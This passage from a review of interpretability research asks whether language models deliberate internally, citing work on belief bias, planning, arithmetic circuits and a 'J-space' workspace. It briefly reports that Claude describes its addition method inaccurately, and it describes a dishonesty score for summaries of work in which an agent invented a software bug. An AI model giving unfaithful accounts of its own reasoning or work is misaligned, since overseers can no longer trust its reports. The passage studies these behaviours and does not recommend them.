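These content effects aren't comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues average two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that answered "valid" to everything would score 50, because the first gap would be 0 and the second 100, even though belief had no influence on its answers. It would score 0 on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure. A fall in Valentino and colleagues' measure may therefore reflect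 less belief bias or just a weaker preference for one answer.

Their own results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. They found that steering one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones, as would happen if the vector just pushed the model towards one answer. With the classifier, the procedure amounts to estimating whether the argument is valid and then pushing the model towards that answer. The jump to 92.6% is good evidence that the activations of Llama 3.2 3B contain more information about the right answer than the model uses. But that information may be about sentence patterns rather than validity itself, because the stored examples come from the same 24 schemes as the test problems.

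The steering vectors had mixed effects on other tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, steering with the original vectors raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. On another reasoning test, no model improved. If the vectors strengthened logical reasoning in general, they should have done better on these tests.

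*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small networks to convert the activations for a sentence like "All flowers need water" into those for "All X need Y", and uses the results to steer the model. The intervention is tailored to each sentence and doesn't require an estimate of the right answer, so it is a more direct attempt to separate logical form from content.

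### Separate heads and shared directions

Kim and colleagues appear to have found logic and belief in separate places, and Bertolazzi and colleagues appear to have found them mixed together. These findings can both hold, because two separate heads can write to the residual stream along the same direction. If one head adds 2 for a valid argument and another subtracts 3 for an implausible conclusion, later layers receive only the sum, −1. Researchers who ablated the heads one at a time would find logic and belief separate, even though the two are entangled in the sum.

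The experiments also differ in nearly every other respect. GPT-2 Medium is far smaller than any model that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. It only had to supply the last word of a valid conclusion, so it never had to reject anything. The evidence about directions comes from late layers, just before the model gives a verdict. Both accounts could be right about a single model, but studies of different models don't show that they are.

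*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, identifies some attention heads as sensitive to content and others as sensitive to abstract structure. The activity of the three most content-sensitive heads predicted most of the variation in how people responded to scenarios that differed by a word or two. The study then ablated each group, with randomly chosen heads for comparison, and measured how closely the model's answers still correlated with people's. It attributes the content effects shared by people and the model to the content-sensitive heads. However, correlation with human answers doesn't measure logical accuracy, so it can't establish a double dissociation between logic and belief.

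### Does anything inside the model register the conflict?

On some dual-process theories, deliberation starts when something detects that two answers disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) looked for a related signal by comparing inputs containing conflicting information with matched inputs that had no conflict. For most kinds of conflict, activations in the middle and late layers separated the two with an AUC above 0.85. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting input scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper calls this "conflict awareness", but the result only shows that the difference can be read from the activations. The paper also tested conflicting information in the prompt, not a conflict between logic and belief.

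A linear probe could provide a strict test of whether a network represents conflict between logic and belief in syllogisms. If validity and plausibility are each coded as +1 or −1, logic and belief conflict when the two numbers differ. When the four combinations of validity and plausibility are equally common, any weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for detecting conflict. So if a probe could detect conflict in a balanced set of syllogisms, the network would have to contain more than separate signals for validity and plausibility. Feed-forward blocks can combine these signals incidentally, so the experimenter would still have to change the conflict signal and test whether the model then relied more on logic.

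A conflict signal that leads to deliberation should also appear before the deliberation begins. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that classifies every token of a long chain of thought as showing no conflict or one of three kinds of conflict, using only the activations at that token. Applied to syllogisms, this method could show whether signs of conflict appear before a model starts to recheck its reasoning or only after it has written that something is wrong.

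### Which hypotheses survive?

In its direct answers, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 80% of valid arguments and 17% of invalid ones. Logic therefore changed its acceptance rate by 63 percentage points, while plausibility changed it by 35. In the 1983 human experiments, the corresponding figures were 32 and 47. These results rule out the claim that a single forward pass judges only plausibility, which is the crudest version of the view that deliberation exists only in written text. The broader view is still tenable if intuition includes logical intuitions, as De Neys argues, and it fits well with the large drop in bias after chain of thought.

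The evidence is also consistent with one graded process. This explanation needs only a score to which validity and plausibility both contribute, and it accounts for the overlapping directions, the cross-steering and perhaps the effect of chain of thought. Two separate circuits remain possible, mainly because of the findings on attention heads, but no study discussed here has removed a belief circuit and left logic intact. The evidence for one circuit with two modes is weakest. The vector that Bertolazzi and colleagues built from the difference between two tasks could switch the model from judging truth to judging validity, but it could also just make the model more likely to answer "valid".

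Qwen2.5-32B would be a good model for a decisive test, because its weights are public and its content effect is large. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Use equal numbers of the four types of syllogism, and ask half the time whether the argument is valid and half the time whether it is invalid.
2. Patch between prompts that differ only in validity, and between prompts that differ only in plausibility, to find the components that carry each difference.
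3. Ablate each set of components on new forms of syllogism, with random components of the same size as a control. Measure the effects of logic and plausibility separately.
4. Swap the plausibility signal between individual problems and record how far each answer's log-odds move.
5. Repeat the measurements at the end of a chain of thought.

Similar shifts on every problem in step 4 would point to a single graded process, and large shifts on only some problems would point to a switch, as with the two invented machines. If there is a switch, the ablations in step 3 would show whether logic and belief each have their own components, as they would with two circuits, or share most of them, as they would with one circuit that has two modes. If the model deliberates only in the text, logic should never override belief in its direct answers, and its answer after a chain of thought should depend on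 the intermediate conclusions it has written.

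## Does a network reason in steps before it answers?

A language model's forward pass goes through its layers in order, so an early layer could work out one result and a later layer could use it to work out another. If a pass does this rather than only recalling associations, it is less plausible that the model deliberates only in written text. Researchers have looked for such steps in language models, and for planning in networks that play games.

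### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since texts often mention them together.

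The attribution graph for this prompt contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The researchers then tested this route in the model itself by suppressing the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin.

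In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features they had found using a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Other swaps also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention when the new place wasn't a US state.

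So the model computes an intermediate result, stores it, and answers differently when an experimenter changes it. It passes the test for working memory suggested earlier without writing out the intermediate result.

This shows that a model can reason in steps before it answers, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes.

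### When knowing both facts isn't enough

Researchers call the Dallas question a two-hop question. Models often fail such questions even when they can answer each half. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models generalise reliably when the second hop stays within the training distribution but fail when it falls outside, even though they have learned both facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also links success on multi-hop questions to the content of a model's pretraining data.

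The order of the layers suggests one reason a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. Suppose a model with 40 layers works out "Texas" by layer 20, but the components that retrieve the capital of Texas are all in layers 10 to 15. Those components can retrieve the capital if the prompt mentions Texas, but if the model has to work out "Texas" itself, the result arrives too late for them to use. Training on questions that use the capital of Texas as a second step could give later layers their own copy of the fact, but a fact learned only in isolation would have no such copy. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping activations through the same layers repeatedly, a remedy that fits this explanation.

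Successive hops may not occupy successive layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that they do, and examines questions with two, three and four hops. It also covers cases where a model gets each individual fact right but the combined question wrong.

Someone who knows two facts and has a moment to think can usually combine them, even if they have never practised that combination. If a network can chain only the kinds of facts it has practised chaining, its unwritten reasoning looks more like a trained skill than general-purpose deliberation.

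It's still unclear how many steps the strongest models of 2026 can chain without writing them out. This is hard to measure fairly because a model may have a shortcut for a common combination of facts, as it does for Dallas and Austin. Test questions would have to combine facts that are unlikely to have been combined in the training data, and researchers would have to check that the intermediate result affects the answer.

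### A rhyme chosen in advance

Writing a rhyme requires a different kind of step, because the last word of a line restricts the words before it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that did not plan ahead would write most of the second line and then search for a final word that rhymed and made sense.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

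The researchers could also choose the word that ended a line. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and activated a feature for "green", which changed the line's last word. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a new line that led up to the word sensibly. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

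The evidence that the model uses this plan is strong, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may have written without a plan.

The model forms the plan during the forward pass at the line break, and later passes can use attention to read it from the activations at that position. The plan therefore lasts for several words without appearing in any of them, which challenges the view that a model can carry its reasoning from one pass to the next only in writing.

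### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To find out how the same model adds, Lindsey and colleagues recorded when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph had two main paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5".

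The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because the correct sum is then the nearest number with the correct last digit. It doesn't require carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was the method children learn in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone. The method used to build the graphs might have missed a separate carrying step, but the paths in the graphs lead to 95 without one.

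Lindsey and colleagues explain the gap between how the model adds and how it says it adds by the different ways it learns to do each. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and those explanations don't have to match its own method. People also give explanations that don't match how they reasoned, as Wason and Evans found with the selection task. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it deliberated.

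The features for adding also become active outside arithmetic problems. The one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 became active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

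The expression (4 + 5) × 3 gives an even closer parallel with dual-process theory. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer "9" by default. But when the context indicates that there is more to calculate, they also feed a later step that uses the 9 to reach 27. The model thus has a ready answer that would be wrong, much as a person does in the bat-and-ball problem. This is only one graph, and the researchers call it suggestive.

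### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined arithmetic down to the level of single neurons to find out whether language models use a general algorithm or have memorised the answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Patching activations between arithmetic prompts with different answers showed which components matter. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the study's measure. Within each of these blocks, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance on a given operation.

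Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It takes several such rules together to give the answer. In the following example, the first rule is real, but the other two and all the scores are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
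| Answer ends in 8 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Answer between 140 and 160 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The correct answer, 158, is the only one of the four that satisfies every rule. Its logit is 2 higher than each of the others, so it is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as each of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. The researchers then removed all the neurons matched to a given type, testing one type at a time. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The drop isn't larger partly because other rules still support the right answer. Removing neurons for several types of rule that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing the same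 number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

The model's mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of rules. Problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but in total those neurons supported the correct answer a little less. This differs from a child forgetting to carry a 1, where one particular step fails.

The method limits the conclusion in two ways. In these models each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) is a single token, so the model never receives the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the rule types by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

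### Heads that handle roles instead of words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about a different task. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example, such as "dog lamp dog, tree cup tree, fish sky". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word should be "fish". If it were ABB, as in "dog lamp lamp", the next word should be "sky". The model got 95% right, even though the researchers picked the tokens at random, so associations between particular words couldn't help.

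They propose that three groups of attention heads do this in sequence:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* mark the last word of each example by its role, for instance "same as the first word".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the complete examples to predict the role of the missing word.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the incomplete example.

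The main experiment separates roles from words. It uses pairs of prompts such as "dog lamp dog, tree cup tree, fish sky" and "lamp dog dog, cup tree tree, sky fish". The first follows the pattern ABA and the second ABB, but the correct next word in both is "fish". A head's output is then copied from the second prompt into the first. If the output represents the word "fish", the answer should stay the same. If it represents the role "same as the second word", the answer should change to "sky", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the outputs of certain heads in the early and middle layers made the model more likely to answer "sky".

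The researchers found the retrieval heads by using pairs of prompts with the same pattern but different answers. They also removed heads from each of the three groups, one group at a time, starting with the most important heads, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero in every case. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect. They tested these removals only on the pattern task, so the results show that the heads are necessary for that task but not that the heads are specialised for abstract reasoning.

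The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain content effects. The link to the syllogism experiments is plausible, but no one has yet shown that the same heads are involved in both. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found three heads in the first layer of another model that have the main properties of symbol abstraction heads, so such heads aren't unique to Llama3-70B.

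These findings are compatible with the bag of heuristics. A model has seen small numbers so often that it can learn thousands of useful facts about them, but with randomly chosen words it can rely only on their positions and which of them match. The studies also looked at different parts of the network. Nikankin and colleagues traced the answers to feed-forward neurons, and Yang and colleagues traced them to attention heads. Llama3-70B was in both studies, and its arithmetic results were similar to Llama3-8B's, so one model can use both methods.

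The human evidence is against labelling the heuristics "intuitive" and the symbols "deliberative". In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like ABA and ABB to argue that people process symbols, but their participants were seven-month-old infants, who were probably not engaged in effortful deliberation. Well-practised rules can also be intuitive, so finding that a network applies an abstract rule doesn't show whether its processing is intuitive or deliberative.

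### A chess network that looks ahead

Thinking ahead is easier to define in chess, because a good move often depends on a particular sequence of later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible continuations, but they used only the neural network that suggests moves, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single forward pass. The network treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each square.

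They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though nothing moves there on that turn.

The network's choice of first move depended partly on its activations at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example, counting both players' moves). The researchers changed a small detail of each position, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the layer 10 activations at the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's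 destination, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The chess network also has an attention head that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Removing this connection lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and usually lowered them more than removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head. A probe of the trained network predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, while a similar probe of a network with random weights found that move's destination only 15% of the time.

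These results are good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but they concern a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

The network may look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to find which move it would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, though somewhat weaker than in puzzles the network solves. The correct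 move was usually a check or a capture, but the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that the late layers have learned a preference for safe play, which overrides the calculated solution. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the steered network solved 62.4% of those that an intermediate layer had solved and the output had not. It also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so steering may not always have restored a calculated solution. Some of the improvement probably came from making the network more aggressive, since aggressive moves are often right in puzzles.

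Even so, a late change of answer is not enough to identify deliberation in a network. In Leela, a habit appears to replace the result of reasoning, the reverse of what default-interventionist theories describe. We therefore have to find out what each answer is based on.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works.

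The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to extend these routes from both ends at once, and sometimes dropped a route that was blocked.

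To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the direction of travel at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. In one set of levels they tried to change the agent's own path, and in the other the path of a box. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes.

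| Layer changed | Agent's path (trained probe) | Agent's path (untrained) | Box's path (trained probe) | Box's path (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent followed an altered plan over many moves, which is hard to explain if the plan were only a by-product of its decisions. The untrained vectors sometimes worked too, with widely varying success rates, but did much worse on average.

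The agent also solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the plans they could read from its activations improved. The agent's ability to benefit from this extra time developed during training together with its representations of plans.

However, this agent is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It applies the same three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it can refine a plan in a way that a single pass through a transformer can't. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent with a standard non-recurrent network, so recurrence may help without being essential.

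### Steps without effort

The Dallas and chess experiments show that a network can do more than recall in a forward pass, because it can compute an intermediate result and use it within the same pass. But serial steps are typical of deliberation, not unique to it, and people take many of them without effort. Many Americans could probably name the capital of the state containing Dallas without feeling that they had worked anything out, and a strong chess player may see a short combination at a glance.

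Effort is hard to define for a transformer, because every pass uses the same layers. The Sokoban agent comes closer to showing effort, since extra time improves its plans, but the researchers made it pause. We would have better evidence that an agent controls its effort if it stopped to plan when a level was difficult and moved on when its plan was good enough.

The Dallas result also shows that the earlier test for working memory was too easy to pass. In people, different tasks share the same limited working memory. A transformer may have no such shared limit for these questions, because it has a separate residual stream at every position in the text. It could keep "Texas" at the position of Dallas and "California" at the position of Oakland. To look for a limit, an experimenter could ask which of several cities is in the state with the northernmost capital, and add more cities until accuracy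 fell. Longer lists are harder anyway, so accuracy would have to fall faster than on a similar question that listed the capitals directly.

None of these experiments tests cognitive decoupling, the other defining feature of deliberation. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, they changed the model's activations from outside. A more informative test would be to write "Suppose Dallas were in California" in the prompt and ask for the capital of its state. If the model answered "Sacramento" by way of the California features, and could still use the fact that Dallas is in Texas when the next question required it, that would be evidence of decoupling.

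## Is there a part that only deliberate tasks need?

Psychologists can disrupt deliberation in people by giving them something else to hold in working memory. If a language model also relies on a shared store when it deliberates, emptying that store should damage its deliberate reasoning and leave its more automatic abilities intact. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported something close to this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They describe a small set of internal representations, the J-space, that Claude seems to need for some tasks and not for others. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the main results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

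### Global workspace theory

The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for jobs such as recognising faces or controlling movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes available to all of them when it enters a small shared workspace. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other information. Information that never enters the workspace can still guide the processor that handles it, which is how people keep their balance without thinking about it.

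Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast information. It predicts that a stimulus just strong enough to notice will set off a sudden, widespread burst of activity, called ignition, after about a quarter of a second, while the activity from a slightly weaker stimulus fades away. The workspace can also hold very little at once, so attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

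This theory is about what people have conscious access to, not about two kinds of reasoning. But as in dual-process theory, step-by-step reasoning uses a shared resource of limited capacity, and practised skills can run without it. Gurnee and colleagues borrow this functional part of the theory and take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

They looked for representations with five properties. Claude should be able to report them, call them up on request, reason with them and use each one for many purposes, and it should not need them for routine processing. Their method finds representations that Claude can report, so the experiments had to test whether those representations also have the other four properties.

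### How the Jacobian lens works

A simple way to read a middle layer is to apply the network's output stage to it directly, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the chess network. In language models, this is called the logit lens. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, which may represent the same concept along a different direction. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference.

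Suppose an experimenter raises one number in the residual stream at some layer by 0.01, and one number in the final layer rises by 0.03 as a result. The ratio, 3, is a derivative. A table of these ratios for every pair of numbers is a Jacobian matrix. Attention can carry the effect of the change to later positions in the text, so Gurnee and colleagues include those positions too. They average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text to get one matrix for each layer *ℓ*:

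*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*).

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. (For Sonnet 4.5 they used the second-to-last layer in place of the final one, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.)

Multiplying *J*(*ℓ*) by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If *v* is the vector for "spider", a large value of *v*·*h* means the activation *h* tends to make the model output "spider", now or later. The lens lists the tokens with the highest values of *v*·*h*.

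Averaging over 1,000 passages separates this general tendency from how the model uses a concept in a particular prompt. For example, if a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" when a story mentions a spider, a representation of a spider raises the score of "yes". In another prompt, it might raise the score of "no". These effects should mostly cancel out, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

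In one example, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Claude wrote only that sentence. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of the word "crookedly".

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can produce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that can be produced by adding a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. In a plane with three lens vectors and a limit of one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin instead of the whole plane. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. The J-space part never accounted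 for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The same neurons carry both the J-space part and the remainder, so the J-space is not a group of neurons that someone could cut out.

### Is reportability built into the measure?

The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. They then exchanged the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in its activations:

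*h* → *h* + (*b* − *a*)*u* + (*a* − *b*)*v*,

where *u* and *v* are the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", and *a* and *b* are the amounts of each in *h*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. Claude now said it had been thinking of rugby.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has objected that reportability is built into the measure. That is a fair criticism of this experiment, because the lens selects vectors by their tendency to make Claude say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues themselves expect some connection with verbal report because of how the lens is built.

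Part of their answer was to start from vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they recorded Claude's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the rest, and repeated the swaps with each part, keeping the changes equal in size.

| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item among Claude's top five answers |
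|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Rest of the concept vectors, with the relevant J-space content held at its normal values | 0% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector, so to make the changes equal in size, the researchers had to magnify it nearly four times as much as the rest (√(93.5/6.5) ≈ 3.8). The 59% therefore shows how much effect these directions have for their size, not how much they contribute at their natural strength. The last row is more informative because it shows that the rest of the vector affected Claude's reports only through the J-space. But Claude still had to report something in this task, so a full answer to Hoel needs a task in which Claude uses a concept without naming it.

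### From spider to ant

One such task is completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" at middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, Claude answered "6".

The lens picks out the "spider" vector because it tends to make Claude say "spider". That doesn't guarantee that replacing it with the "ant" vector will make Claude answer "6". On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, a randomly chosen swap made the answer that matched the swap Claude's top choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

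The "spider" vector might have contained a trace of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. The researchers checked this by swapping the answers themselves. If the animal vectors worked by carrying traces of the answers, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

They also repeated the experiment using probes built without the lens to detect the intermediate concepts. The J-space part of a probe typically explained 10–15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, about as often as swapping lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest of the probe worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the J-space content of the intermediate concept at its normal values. This is the best reply to Hoel's objection,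 because the representations that Claude can put into words also carry most of the effect of an intermediate step that it never mentions.

In a longer calculation, the same swap has different effects depending on where in the reasoning it occurs. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude has to find 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers made these changes in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
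| None | 49 | 21 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Later steps therefore use whatever intermediate result is in the J-space, as one would expect if it were a working memory. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 made almost no difference, so Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result into it.

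A training experiment also tested the link between speaking and silent reasoning. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but never trained it on how to behave in the task. The training still changed its behaviour when nobody asked it to reflect. When summarising work in which an agent had invented a software bug, the trained model had an average dishonesty score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the original model. Removing 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

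### One representation with many uses

If the J-space works like a shared workspace, different processes should be able to use the same representation. The researchers made the same swap, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

Countries turned out to be the most favourable case. The full experiment had four categories, each with four kinds of question and 48 swaps.

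| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 |

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there along directions that don't match any single token. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell which. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it could easily miss part of a workspace. For now, the evidence for shared representations is strong for countries and patchy elsewhere.

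Another experiment is relevant to cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was written in Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the lens, and they took the reading of a probe for Python code after removing the probe's J-space part. They did the same for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples in each category.

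The instruction typically raised the lens's reading of the imagined property by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Examples that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. Claude therefore represented the supposition in the J-space with little change in how it represented the text elsewhere. Decoupling requires this separation, but Claude only had to imagine the property, not reason from it.

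### Changing Spanish to French

The theory also predicts that Claude can use the same information without the J-space when the task is routine. The researchers gave Claude eight short passages, one in Spanish, and asked several questions about each. In the question that followed the Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
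| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but it changed the answer only when Claude had to report the language or work something out from it.

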